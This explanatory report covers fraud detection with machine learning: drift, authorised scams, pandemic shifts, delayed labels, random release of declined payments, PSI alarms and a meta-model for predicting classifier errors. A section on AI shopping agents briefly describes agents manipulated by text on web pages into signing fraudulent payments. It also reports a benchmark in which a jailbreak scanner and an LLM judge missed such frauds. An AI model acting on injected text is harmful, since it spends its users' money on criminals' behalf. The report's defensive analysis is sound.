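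They compared many ways of reusing the old model. Models trained only on the original setting did best when the new setting had few labelled payments, and methods that combined both sets of data did best when there were more. Combining two models, one trained on the original setting alone and one trained on both, worked well in most cases. This improved detection by around 15% over using the old model unchanged, and Worldline was integrating it into its production system.

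*Transfer Learning Strategies for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lebichot, Verhelst and colleagues, 2021) describes its solution in the abstract as highly accurate and hardly sensitive to the number of labelled samples. If that holds elsewhere, a bank entering a new market could have a usable classifier without first waiting for thousands of confirmed frauds.

These results suggest that a fraud classifier can still be useful outside the channel in which it was trained. With few labels in the new setting, the old model was the best starting point available. But the 15% improvement is relative to the unchanged model, so it leaves unclear how much fraud that model missed and whether a model trained on years of labelled data from the new setting would have caught far more. The two settings were also much alike, with similar inputs and payments from the same 183 days.

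## When criminals and customers behave in new ways

Criminals may change their behavior when a bank updates its fraud classifier, but customers don't shop differently because of the update. Once the bank blocks a type of fraud, that type is no longer profitable, so criminals have a reason to look for another. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a research agenda, calls this change adversarial drift. Natural drift has causes unrelated to the detection system, such as a redesign of a shop's website.

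Changes in criminals' behavior tend to cause different errors from changes in customers' behavior. If only the criminals change, a classifier with a fixed threshold usually catches a smaller share of fraud, so its recall falls while its false-positive rate stays the same. If only the honest customers change, recall stays the same, and the false-positive rate rises or falls depending on whether their new habits look more or less like fraud.

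### How criminals respond to a classifier

Suppose thieves mostly use stolen card details to buy expensive electronics. A classifier learns this from the log, and the bank starts refusing such purchases. Some thieves give up, and others buy things that the bank still lets through. The classifier gives these purchases low fraud scores because nearly all similar purchases in its log were honest. After some weeks, cardholders dispute the payments, the bank retrains the classifier using the disputes as labels, and the new method stops working too. According to the research agenda, fraudsters also occasionally retry an old method to see whether the system still catches it, which is a problem for a classifier trained only on recent months.

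British figures are consistent with this kind of adaptation. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) compiles data from banks and card issuers on remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by mail order. Between 2016 and 2025 the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.44 million to 3.20 million, but total losses barely changed, from £432 million to £424 million. The average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance attributes the fall to stronger authentication, including one-time passcodes, and says that criminals now deceive customers to get these codes.

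A classifier trained on the 2016 cases would have learned to associate fraud with larger amounts. A £132 payment also looks more like ordinary shopping than a £300 one, so the amount is probably a weaker clue than it used to be, even for a classifier trained on new data. The averages don't show how much worse any bank's classifier performed.

Criminals have limited freedom to adapt to a fraud classifier. Much of the research on fooling classifiers concerns images, where an attacker can alter almost anything. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains why payments are harder. Every attempt requires a stolen or cloned card, which costs money and which the bank may block. The score also depends on the card's earlier payments, so the same purchase can succeed on one card and fail on another. Neither customers nor criminals can see other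 inputs, such as the recent number of frauds at a payment terminal. Criminals learn little even from an accepted payment, since an investigator may still block the card afterwards, and the bank may have retrained its classifier in the meantime.

Corrupting the training data is harder still. A gang would have to add enough payments to influence a classifier trained on the huge number that a bank processes, although it would need fewer if the classifier gave extra weight to recent payments.

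Lunghi and colleagues analyse the obstacles but don't measure how well criminals overcome them. They leave open how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. A bank would benefit from knowing, because defences against deliberate evasion usually reduce accuracy to some extent. If the threat is small, the bank gets more false alarms or misses more ordinary fraud because of a defence it didn't need. According to the 2021 research agenda, there is also little insight into how fraudsters change their attacks in response to detection.

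### Scams in which the customer makes the payment

A criminal who can persuade a customer to send money doesn't need a stolen card or password. UK Finance calls this authorised fraud. The victim may believe they are investing in a fund, helping a partner they met online or paying their solicitor. They make the payment from their own phone with the right password, and may well insist on making it after the bank has shown a warning.

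A classifier trained on stolen cards and passwords treats a customer's genuine details, such as their usual device, as evidence that a payment is safe. Suppose 95% of legitimate payments come from the customer's usual device, but only 5% of payments by thieves do. Seeing the usual device then divides the odds of fraud by 19. If a large payment to a new recipient has a 9% probability of being fraudulent before the classifier considers the device, the usual device lowers that to 0.5%. But scam victims use their usual device as often as anyone else, so if the danger is a scam, the probability should stay at 9%.

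Training on past scams would correct this error, but it wouldn't make the device informative. The classifier would have to rely on other clues, such as the amount, the recipient's account and the customer's earlier payments, which can also be weak. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with smaller payments that don't look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. By then the recipient is no longer new to the customer. Some useful evidence comes from outside the payment system, and a British scheme called Scams Signal now gives banks real-time signals from mobile phone networks.

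Authorised fraud is much rarer than unauthorised fraud, but each case is far more expensive. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports UK Finance's figures for the first half of 2026 (APP stands for authorised push payment):

| | Losses | Change from first half of 2025 | Cases | Change from first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £343.5 million | −2% | 1.64 million | −17% |
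| Authorised | £316 million | +22% | 138,345 | +25% |

Authorised fraud made up 8% of the cases and 48% of the losses. A classifier that caught every unauthorised case in the table and none of the authorised ones would have had a recall of 92% by number of cases but only 52% by value.

UK Finance believes better detection and authentication are pushing criminals towards these scams, according to *UK Finance*, a Paypers article on the same half-year figures. The annual totals only partly support this. Authorised losses reached £576 million in 2025, up 19% in a year, but they had been slightly higher in 2021, at £583 million. Authorised and unauthorised losses both fell between 2021 and 2023 and both rose in 2024, which doesn't fit a steady move from one to the other. Victims can also take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a scam, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 came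 from scams that began earlier. UK Finance also represents the banks and wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention, so it has an interest in emphasising scams that begin online.

The changing mix of scams is better evidence of adaptation. In one group, the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, and a criminal redirects the money to another account. British banks can often catch this by comparing the name the customer enters with the name on the account. These scams caused over half of authorised losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. In the other group, the victim pays the person or company they meant to pay, which turns out to be dishonest. The names match, so the check doesn't catch these scams. Losses from them rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

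European data also show that authentication is less effective against scams than against stolen cards. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank studied strong customer authentication, which requires customers to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone (EBA, 2025). Card payments that used it had less fraud, but its effect on bank transfers was less clear. Transfer fraud caused €2.2 billion in losses in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of that, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payments.

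Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025), a trade-press article on the same data, adds that manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers. (Its higher total may include money that was later recovered.) But fraud losses on European cards rose faster that year than losses on transfers, by 29% compared with 16%.

### The pandemic of 2020

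Honest customers can also change their behaviour faster than a model can learn. *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, Heaven's article for MIT Technology Review, lists the top ten Amazon.com searches for the week of 12 to 18 April 2020. All ten were for masks, paper products or disinfectants. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego, which were usually near the top, had dropped out within a few days. According to the Benton Institute's extract from the article, demand for pandemic products peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States.

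Fraud models had trouble with the new habits, according to The Batch's *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, a summary of Heaven's article. Featurespace, which sells fraud detection, had to revise its models because they used to raise alerts when purchases of power tools and gardening supplies surged.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a million payments used to include 250 purchases of power tools by people who had never bought any before, 200 of them honest and 50 by thieves. A good classifier gives each of these purchases a fraud score of 20%, and a bank that flags scores above 10% flags them all. During a lockdown, the honest purchases rise to 2,000 while the thieves' stay at 50. The true probability of fraud is now 2.4%, but the old classifier still gives 20%, so the bank flags all 2,050 purchases, including ten times as many honest ones as before and no more fraudulent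 ones.

Models for online shopping also had problems. The Batch reports that a rise in bulk orders broke one company's system for predicting how much stock it would need. It also says that Amazon's recommender, which normally favoured products that Amazon could ship itself, seemed to be promoting sellers who handled their own deliveries. This may not have been a failure, since Amazon's warehouses were under strain. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) likewise reports that consumer businesses had to alter their AI systems.

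A recommender can lag behind changes in demand because it learns from a long period. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 phone cases a day all year, and 50 masks a day until demand jumps to 5,000 a day for the last five days. Over the year it has sold 365,000 phone cases and 43,000 masks. A recommender that ranks products by yearly sales will still put phone cases first, although masks now sell five times as fast. Real recommenders use more than total sales and can give extra weight to recent sales, but that weight has to be large to overcome a year of old data in five days.

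None of these examples comes with an error rate from before and after the change. UK Finance's tables allow a rough comparison for British card fraud:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase fraud, cases | 2,157,418 | 2,417,866 |
| Lost and stolen card fraud, cases | 460,142 | 321,994 |
| Losses from all card fraud | £620.6 million | £574.2 million |
| Share of attempted card fraud prevented, by value | 62% | 63% |

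The last row is the amount prevented divided by the sum of prevented and actual losses. Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell by 30%, after rising the year before. UK Finance doesn't give a cause, but people spent less time in shops, where thieves could have used the cards. By 2025 the number of cases had risen again, to 449,189. A bank whose classifier had lost the ability to detect this kind of fraud in 2020 would have needed that ability again soon afterwards.

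The share of fraud banks prevented didn't fall in 2020, which suggests their defences as a whole held up. But those defences include rules, passcodes and staff as well as classifiers, and a yearly figure can hide a bad month. More importantly, the figures don't cover false declines, the error that the power-tool example would cause. Most of the harm from fraud detection errors during the pandemic may have fallen on honest customers whose payments were refused, but no one seems to have published a good measurement of that.

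### Payments by AI shopping agents

An AI shopping agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and buy goods or services for a person or firm. The customer and the purchase can both be genuine, but many of the details a classifier normally uses to recognise the customer describe the agent instead.

| Feature | Typical human customer | Malicious bot | Legitimate shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
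| Typing | Uneven, with corrections | Instant or absent | Instant or absent |
| Browsing path | Several pages, with some backtracking | Straight to payment | Straight to the product, or no pages at all |
| Speed | Minutes | Seconds | Seconds |
| Device | The customer's own phone or laptop | A rented server | A server that many customers' agents share |

The last two columns are almost the same, so a classifier that learned to distinguish people from bots may refuse an honest agent. Suppose 1,000 payments used to be made at machine speed, and half of them were fraudulent. If legitimate agents raise the number of honest payments at that speed from 500 to 20,000 while the number of fraudulent ones stays at 500, only 2.4% of the fast payments will be fraudulent. An operator who keeps treating speed as suspicious will then refuse many honest purchases, but ignoring speed would mean losing a useful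 way to catch bots.

Some of these features may be missing altogether. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) found a session identifier, which links the actions of a single visit, on only 0.47% of the real agent payments it examined. A classifier can't reconstruct a browsing path without one. But every payment had an identifier for the agent, so it would still be possible to build a spending history for each agent.

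It isn't clear how much fraud already involves shopping agents. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, warn in a foreword to UK Finance's report that agents are likely to be the "next force multiplier for global criminals", but they give no figures for agents. BioCatch measured a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, which it attributes to more schemes that manipulate people. UK Finance's card-fraud tables don't separate payments by agents from other remote purchases.

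### A test with honest identities and dishonest sellers

*Agentic Commerce Bench*, released in September 2026, provides measurements, although on artificial data. Srivastava and Paul work at Gordon AI, a company with a commercial interest in agent payments. They generated sessions in which an agent makes a series of payments, basing prices and failure rates on 1,647 services and 1,068 payments from a real system. They then added 20 types of fraud. In some, a payment breaks a rule, such as a spending limit. In others, every payment is within the rules and only the pattern is suspicious, or someone has manipulated the agent. In six types, the seller is who they claim to be but overcharges, invents a fee or cheats the buyer in a similar way.

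Srivastava and Paul set their detectors' thresholds using only fraud-free sessions, aiming to flag at most 10% of them. On new fraud-free sessions, the detectors flagged 6.5%. They did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types of fraud, flagging each no more often than fraud-free sessions. These eight included overcharging (3% flagged), invented fees (0%) and payments to a substituted recipient (6%). Another of the eight, in which the seller quietly delivers a cheaper version of the service, was a control that the detectors could not have detected.

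The test contained only 23 to 46 sessions of each type, and the paper gives a margin of error of 19 percentage points for a single type. The result for the eight types together is more certain. The published rates imply that the detectors flagged about 9 of the 261 sessions, while chance would give about 17, although picking out the worst types makes the group look slightly worse than it is. The exact number of undetectable types is less certain. The detectors flagged about four of the 37 sessions (11%) in which an agent paid unusually often, and that could also be luck.

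Overcharging is hard to detect because honest prices also vary. In the fraud-free sessions, 14.6% of purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, and the dishonest sellers charged between 1.15 and 1.70 times. The detectors' price tolerance ended up at 1.45 times. They flagged only 3% of overcharges, which the tolerance doesn't fully explain. If the overcharges had been spread evenly over the sellers' range, about 45% would have exceeded it. Perhaps most of the overcharges were small, or perhaps a price warning alone wasn't enough, because the threshold applies to a combined score from several checks.

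Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. The detectors flagged every session in which a dishonest seller exploited an agent's repeated attempts to pay, but they also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice with no fraudster involved. Detecting double payments is useful, but these detectors can't distinguish fraud from accidents.

The detectors caught 44% of all fraud at the 10% limit on false alarms and 69% at a 20% limit. Existing security software didn't make up for the fraud they missed. The scanner garak caught none of the four types of fraud that can show up in an agent's written reasoning or configuration, although it did recognise a standard jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its rules. A language model used as a judge caught 26% on average and wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest cases.

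There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to a bank. The median payment in the real system was 0.7 US cents, payments couldn't be reversed, and 81.6% of them came from a single agent. Srivastava and Paul wrote both the frauds and the detectors. Gordon AI might benefit if current protection seems inadequate, though most of the detectors that did badly were Srivastava and Paul's own. The explanation for the failures seems to apply more widely than the rates do. Checking a seller's identity can't detect overcharging by a seller whose identity is genuine.

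### A simulation of compromised agents

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) covers larger payments, but in a simulation. Ogunsusi, who works at American Express, started with about 1.3 million artificial card payments and added 1,422 invented agents, each with a spending limit and a list of permitted activities. The simulation included 12,317 attacks of five types. The proposed system combines a fraud classifier with checks on what the agent is allowed to do.

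It detected between 99.7% and 100% of four types of attack, but only 72% of attacks in which a criminal had taken over or manipulated a legitimate agent. It approved 27% of the payments by these compromised agents. Some of the near-perfect results are unsurprising. An agent that buys something outside its permitted scope breaks a rule that the system checks directly, so catching it requires no prediction. A compromised agent still has valid credentials, so the system has to detect that its behaviour is unusual.

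The 72% figure depends on the attacks Ogunsusi invented, so it isn't an estimate of how many compromised agents a bank would catch. Attacks with valid credentials are plausibly harder to detect than violations of an explicit rule, and the simulation's results are consistent with that, but measuring the difference would require data from real payments.

### What a verified identity can show

The card networks have started to give legitimate agents a way to identify themselves. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with a matching public key. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents, replaces the card number with a token, and lets the cardholder decide what the agent may buy.

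These schemes address the problem that honest agents resemble malicious bots. A shop that can verify a signature doesn't have to guess from typing or speed whether the visitor is a known agent. A stable identity also lets a classifier compare a payment with the agent's earlier ones, which makes up for some of the lost information about the customer's device. This doesn't work for a new agent, which has no earlier payments. Srivastava and Paul point out that refusing every agent without a history would be impractical, because every new customer lacks one.

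A valid signature doesn't show why the agent chose a purchase. A criminal may have manipulated the agent through text on a web page, in which case the agent signs the fraudulent payment like any other. If a customer believes in a fake investment and tells an agent to pay into it, the customer, the agent and the permission are all genuine. Banks have the same difficulty with authorised scams, but the agent may also have removed the hesitation or odd browsing that could have given the scam away.

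Better records could help with some of this. Srivastava and Paul note that some checkout systems attach the quoted price to the order, so software could spot an overcharge by comparing that price with the final charge. They also expect customers' fraudulent claims that the agent bought something without permission to become common wherever customers can reverse payments, but they have no data on this yet. A stored spending limit would settle such a dispute if the agent had exceeded it. It would help less if the customer had asked the agent for a good laptop under £900 and disliked the £880 one it bought.

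## Why operators of fraud classifiers notice errors late

A fraud classifier scores a payment within milliseconds, but the bank may need months to learn whether the score was right, and sometimes it never does. The delay depends mostly on how the bank handled the payment. If an investigator reviews the alert, the bank gets a label of fraudulent or legitimate soon afterward. If the payment goes through and the customer disputes it, the label takes weeks or months to arrive. A declined payment gets no label.

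### From the payment to the dispute

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card for a €90 online order on 3 March. The classifier gives the order a score of 4%, too low for an alert. The cardholder reads the statement in April and reports the payment, the bank takes a few more weeks to do the paperwork, and the label "fraud" reaches the training data in May. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that the timing varies a lot because some people check their statements much more often than others.

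*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Mastercard, puts the usual label delay at one to six months. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat describes leaving the most recent 60 days out of training and testing to give disputes time to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between decision and label the "blind period" and estimates that an operator who suspects a problem may wait six months or longer for labels that confirm it.

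The length of the delay is hard to measure. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on modelling payment risk, measures it for payments made in April and May 2026, using the labels that had arrived by October. This leaves out frauds that nobody had reported by then, so the measured delays are probably a little too short.

A wave of fraud can end before operators see it in the labels. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a detection system on nine weeks of real payments. Confirmed frauds rose from 90 in the seventh week to 235 in the eighth, then fell to 103 in the ninth. If the labels took a month to arrive, an operator who relied on them would notice the surge about three weeks after it had ended.

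Delayed labels also make a classifier's recent results look better than they are. Investigators confirm flagged frauds within days, but the bank learns of missed ones more slowly, through cardholders' disputes. Suppose there are 100 frauds in January and the classifier flags 60 of them. By early February, cardholders have disputed 10 of the other 40. The bank then knows of 70 frauds, so the classifier's recall appears to be 86% (60 of 70). After all the disputes have arrived, the figure drops to the true 60%.

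Suppose the classifier gets worse and flags only 40 of 100 frauds in June. If cardholders have again disputed a quarter of the 60 missed frauds by early July, recall appears to be 40 out of 55, or 73%. An operator who compares this with the final figure for January will think that recall has risen from 60% to 73%, when it has fallen to 40%. Comparing the early figures for both months avoids this mistake, since January's was 86%, but only if cardholders report fraud as quickly as before.

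Some labels stay wrong however long the operator waits. If the classifier misses a fraud and the cardholder never notices it, the bank eventually records the payment as genuine. The classifier's mistake then counts as a correct decision in every later test, and the next classifier trains on the payment as an example of a genuine one.

### What investigators can and can't see

Investigators are the bank's fastest source of labels. If honest customers' new habits set off more false alarms, the investigators will notice within days that a smaller share of their alerts are fraud. They won't notice a new kind of fraud that gets low scores, because it never reaches them.

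The payments that investigators label also differ from ordinary traffic. They are the ones that the current classifier scored as riskiest, along with other recent payments on the same cards, and a much higher share of them are fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on investigators' feedback and another on delayed labels, and averaged the two classifiers' scores. They tested this on more than 54 million online payments from ten months of 2014 and 2015, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week.

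| Labels used for training | Share of alerted payments that were fraud | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, in separate classifiers | 77% | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 73% | 0.87 |
| All labels from the past week, without delay | 63% | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, mixed in one classifier | 61% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 0.94 |

No bank could have all the past week's labels immediately, but that row helps to show the effect of the delay. A delay of only a week lowered the share of alerts that were real from 63% to 57%, although the two classifiers trained on about the same number of days. The classifier trained on feedback alone did better than either, even though feedback covers few payments. Its low ROC-AUC shows that it ranked ordinary payments poorly, but those rarely come near the top of the list.

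The percentages make the system look more precise than an investigator would find it, because thieves often use a card several times. Counted by card, the best combination found fraud on 37 of the 100 cards checked each day. The test may also overstate the benefit of feedback, because a real bank blocks a card as soon as it confirms a fraud, while in these historical data the frauds on that card continue. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card number from the inputs, but a classifier might still recognise the card by its spending history.

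A standard correction for unrepresentative training data didn't help. It gives less weight to checked payments that were more likely to be checked. Investigators mostly check likely frauds, so the correction gives the least weight to the examples that matter most. The share of alerts that were real fell from 73% to 68%, although the correction required different random forest software, which may explain some of the drop.

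Updating the classifier with delayed labels alone achieved little. In a version of the test with a 15-day delay, a classifier retrained daily on delayed labels found fraud on 24% of the checked cards, compared with 23% for one that was never retrained. (In data from 2013 the gap was wider, at 24% and 20%.) Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe the payments as seriously affected by concept drift, which seems too strong for a difference of one percentage point. Combining feedback with delayed labels found fraud on 38% of the checked cards.

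Investigators can look for missed fraud by checking some payments at random, but this leaves them less time to check likely frauds. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the effect using 12 million payments over 60 days. When they used five of each day's 100 checks on random payments, detection got significantly worse. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find one fraud roughly every 100 days.

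They had more success by adding 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data each day and labelling them all as genuine. About two of these labels would be wrong on an average day, but the other 998 gave the classifier correct examples of genuine payments. Precision among the top 100 alerts improved by 5.84%. The added payments help the classifier detect familiar kinds of fraud, but they provide no information about fraud that everyone has missed. A 60-day test is also too short to measure how much random checks might help when a new fraud method appears once a year.

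### Releasing declined payments at random

Customers don't file disputes over declined payments, because no money left their accounts. Some honest customers complain, but others pay with a different card and say nothing, so the bank can't calculate its rate of false declines from complaints.

Selective labels also make the next classifier worse. Manapat gives the example of a company that trains a good classifier, retrains it a year later on the same features, and gets much worse results. Manapat argues that the main cause is the old classifier, which has blocked so much fraud that the new one has few examples to learn from. According to the abstract of a PyData talk about Stripe, new models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the kinds of fraud missing from their data. The bank would then let those frauds through until it had relearned them from its losses. It may therefore blame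 concept drift, such as criminals adapting, for an effect of its own decisions.

To estimate how many of the payments it would have blocked were legitimate, Stripe let a small random share of them through. Suppose a bank would decline 900 payments in a week. It releases a random 5%, or 45 payments, and waits for disputes. Nine turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 of the 900, so the bank gives each a weight of 20 and estimates that 9 × 20 = 180 were fraudulent and 720 were legitimate, which means its declines have a precision of about 20%.

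The bank can use the same weights to estimate recall. If cardholders also dispute 60 payments that the classifier had scored as safe, there were about 240 frauds in total, and the classifier caught 180 of them, or 75%. When training a new classifier, the bank can give the released payments a weight of 20 and all the others a weight of 1, so that the blocked kinds of fraud keep their proper share of the training data.

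With only 45 released payments, the estimate is rough. The standard error of the 20% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{45}} \approx 0.06$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 34%. The 900 payments could therefore include anything from about 100 to 300 frauds. The bank can be fairly sure that most of its declines were false, but its recall could be anywhere between about 62% and 84%.

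The nine frauds cost about £1,200, based on the average loss of £132 per case in UK Finance's 2025 figures for remote purchase fraud. Releasing the payments also let 36 honest customers get their purchases. Halving the margin of error would require releasing four times as many payments, which would let through about 36 frauds and cost about £4,800. Random release gives the bank labels it would otherwise never get, but the bank still has to wait for disputes before it gets them.

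A bank can reduce the cost by releasing more payments with scores just above the threshold and very few with scores near the maximum, which are almost certainly fraud. Manapat gives the example of a risk team that accepts $10,000 of deliberate losses a month, which is best spent on the payments the classifier is least sure about. The bank then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. But if it releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one released has a weight of 10,000. Stripe computed precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, and at first the results jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

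The calculation also assumes that the payments are independent, which isn't true if a thief keeps trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of release, a thief who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Manapat recommends making one random decision for the whole checkout session, so that either all the attempts go through or none do.

### Drift alarms and the population stability index

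Operators who can't wait for labels can check whether the payments have changed. According to Khan and Sadaoui, detectors that compare old and new data don't need labels, unlike those that track a model's errors, but they raise more false alarms.

A common comparison is the population stability index (PSI). The operator divides a feature such as the amount into groups. If $p_j$ is the share of payments in group $j$ in the reference data, usually the training data, and $q_j$ is its share now, then

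$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (q_j - p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

The index is zero if all the shares are the same, and any difference makes it larger. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual reading: below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

Here is a payment processor's traffic before and after a chain of furniture shops becomes a customer:

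| Amount | Share before | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €50 | 60% | 35% | 0.135 |
| €50 to €200 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Over €200 | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.363 |

The PSI is well above 0.25, so the alarm goes off. But if the furniture payments are exactly as risky as other payments of the same size, the change is only covariate shift, and the classifier's scores can be as accurate as before.

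The opposite error, missing a real failure, is more dangerous. If 1,000 of every million payments in the original traffic are fraudulent, all of them over €200, and the thieves then switch to payments under €50, a classifier that relies heavily on the amount will miss most of the fraud. But because fraud is so rare, the share of payments under €50 rises only from 60.0% to 60.1%, the share over €200 falls from 10.0% to 9.9%, and the PSI is about 0.00001. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that thieves may also deliberately imitate ordinary shopping.

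Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't solve the problem. With a million payments, a strict statistical test could detect a shift of a tenth of a percentage point, but it would also detect the ordinary shifts that happen every weekend and school holiday.

Applying the PSI to the classifier's scores instead of its inputs isn't much better. If the number of flagged payments falls from 2,000 to 1,200 per million, the PSI for flagged and unflagged payments is only 0.0004. A simple count of alerts would show a 40% drop, which is hard to overlook, but the operator couldn't tell from it whether there was less fraud or the classifier was missing more of it.

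### Alarms when nothing has changed

The usual PSI limits also don't depend on the number of payments. If nothing has changed and the reference data are large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of new payments. With ten groups, that is 0.18 for 50 payments and almost zero for a million. This matters when a bank monitors a small country or a single type of merchant, where there may be few payments.

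Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five detectors raise false alarms. Singh used about 30,000 records with 14 features from Adult Income, a public dataset often used to test machine learning, rather than payment data. Random batches of these records simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift, and Singh repeated the simulation five times. The population stability index (PSI) used ten groups and an alarm level of 0.2. In a separate test, Singh gradually increased the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years.

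Three of the other detectors are statistical tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, while LSDD and MMD compare several features at once. The fifth detector trains a classifier to tell old data from new, much as Lucas and colleagues did with Belgian card payments.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, with 50 records a day | With 100 | With 200 | With 500 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
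|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |

With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm every day although nothing had changed. With 150, it raised false alarms on 12.2 days out of 30, and with 300 or more it raised none. This agrees with the arithmetic above and probably applies to payments too.

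The results for the statistical tests are harder to trust. At Singh's 5% significance level, a single test should give a false alarm on about 1.5 days out of 30, and separate tests of 14 features should give many more, but the table shows far fewer. Singh also claims that a stricter level, meant to allow for multiple tests, greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables list identical numbers with and without it. The experiment also had no model making predictions, so it can't show whether a detected drift would be harmless or disastrous.

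### Predicting errors with a second model

Mastercard's Sethi and colleagues tried to estimate a fraud classifier's errors before the labels arrive. Their system, PRODEM, adds a meta-model that receives the same inputs as the classifier. The meta-model is trained to reproduce the classifier's score and to predict the probability that the classifier's decision is wrong. The classifier is a set of decision trees, chosen because a live system has to be fast and easy to explain. The meta-model doesn't have to make live decisions, so it can be a larger model, such as a neural network.

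PRODEM treats a flagged payment as a false positive if the meta-model considers the decision likely to be wrong, and as a detected fraud otherwise. If the classifier flags 1,000 payments and the meta-model doubts 600 of them, the estimate is 600 false positives and 400 detected frauds. PRODEM raises an alarm if any of three estimates gets bad enough compared with its starting value:

- The share of fraud detected, by value, falls below 0.75 times its starting value.
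- The number of false positives per detected fraud exceeds 1.25 times its starting value.
- The total number of false positives exceeds 1.25 times its starting value.

Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on two private datasets, each covering nine months. One contains more than 3 million card payments a month, with fraud in 0.42% of the approved ones. The other contains about 5 million card accounts a month, 0.91% of them with fraud. They trained the fraud classifier on the first two months and the meta-model on the third, then tested on the remaining six. Month 1 in the table below is the first month of testing.

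| | Card payments | Card accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in false positives, months 1 to 6 | +201% | +173% |
| PRODEM's estimate | +170% | +144% |
| Change in share of fraud value detected, months 1 to 6 | −56% | −32% |
| PRODEM's estimate | −34% | −51% |
| First alarm from PRODEM | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| First alarm from four older methods | Month 5 or 6 | Month 5 or 6 |

The classifier deteriorated badly, and PRODEM correctly estimated the direction of the change every time. Its estimates of false positives were fairly close, but its estimates of detected fraud were much less reliable. It underestimated the decline in detected fraud for payments and overestimated it for accounts.

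For individual payments, 66% of the errors that the meta-model predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors. The best figures for two simpler methods, which flag decisions where the classifier had low confidence, were 51% and 48%. These results imply that the meta-model could also improve the decisions. For every 100 errors, it would flag 64 wrong decisions and about 33 correct ones. Reversing all the flagged decisions would leave about 69 errors.

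PRODEM's advantage of one or two months over older methods is less certain. One of these was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied to the 20 most important features at a significance level of 1%. With 3 million payments a month, that test should detect differences of little more than a tenth of a percentage point, so it's strange that it raised no alarm until month 6. Perhaps Sethi and colleagues used small samples or an extra rule that they don't mention. They criticise the PSI but didn't test it. They also didn't compare PRODEM with waiting for labels. If most labels arrived after a month or two, an operator could have noticed the decline from them at around the same time.

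An alarm in month 4 may not be early, either. If false positives on card payments had risen steadily to three times their original number, they would have passed the alarm level by about month 3. Either most of the increase came later or PRODEM was slow to react.

Some parts of the method require labels that the bank wouldn't have yet. The formula for the share of fraud detected divides by the true total value of fraud, which is unknown during the blind period. The two rules about false positives don't have this problem. The meta-model also requires labels showing which of the classifier's decisions were wrong in the month before testing. If those labels took three months to arrive, the meta-model would be ready just in time for the alarm in month 4, but if they took six, the test would already be over.

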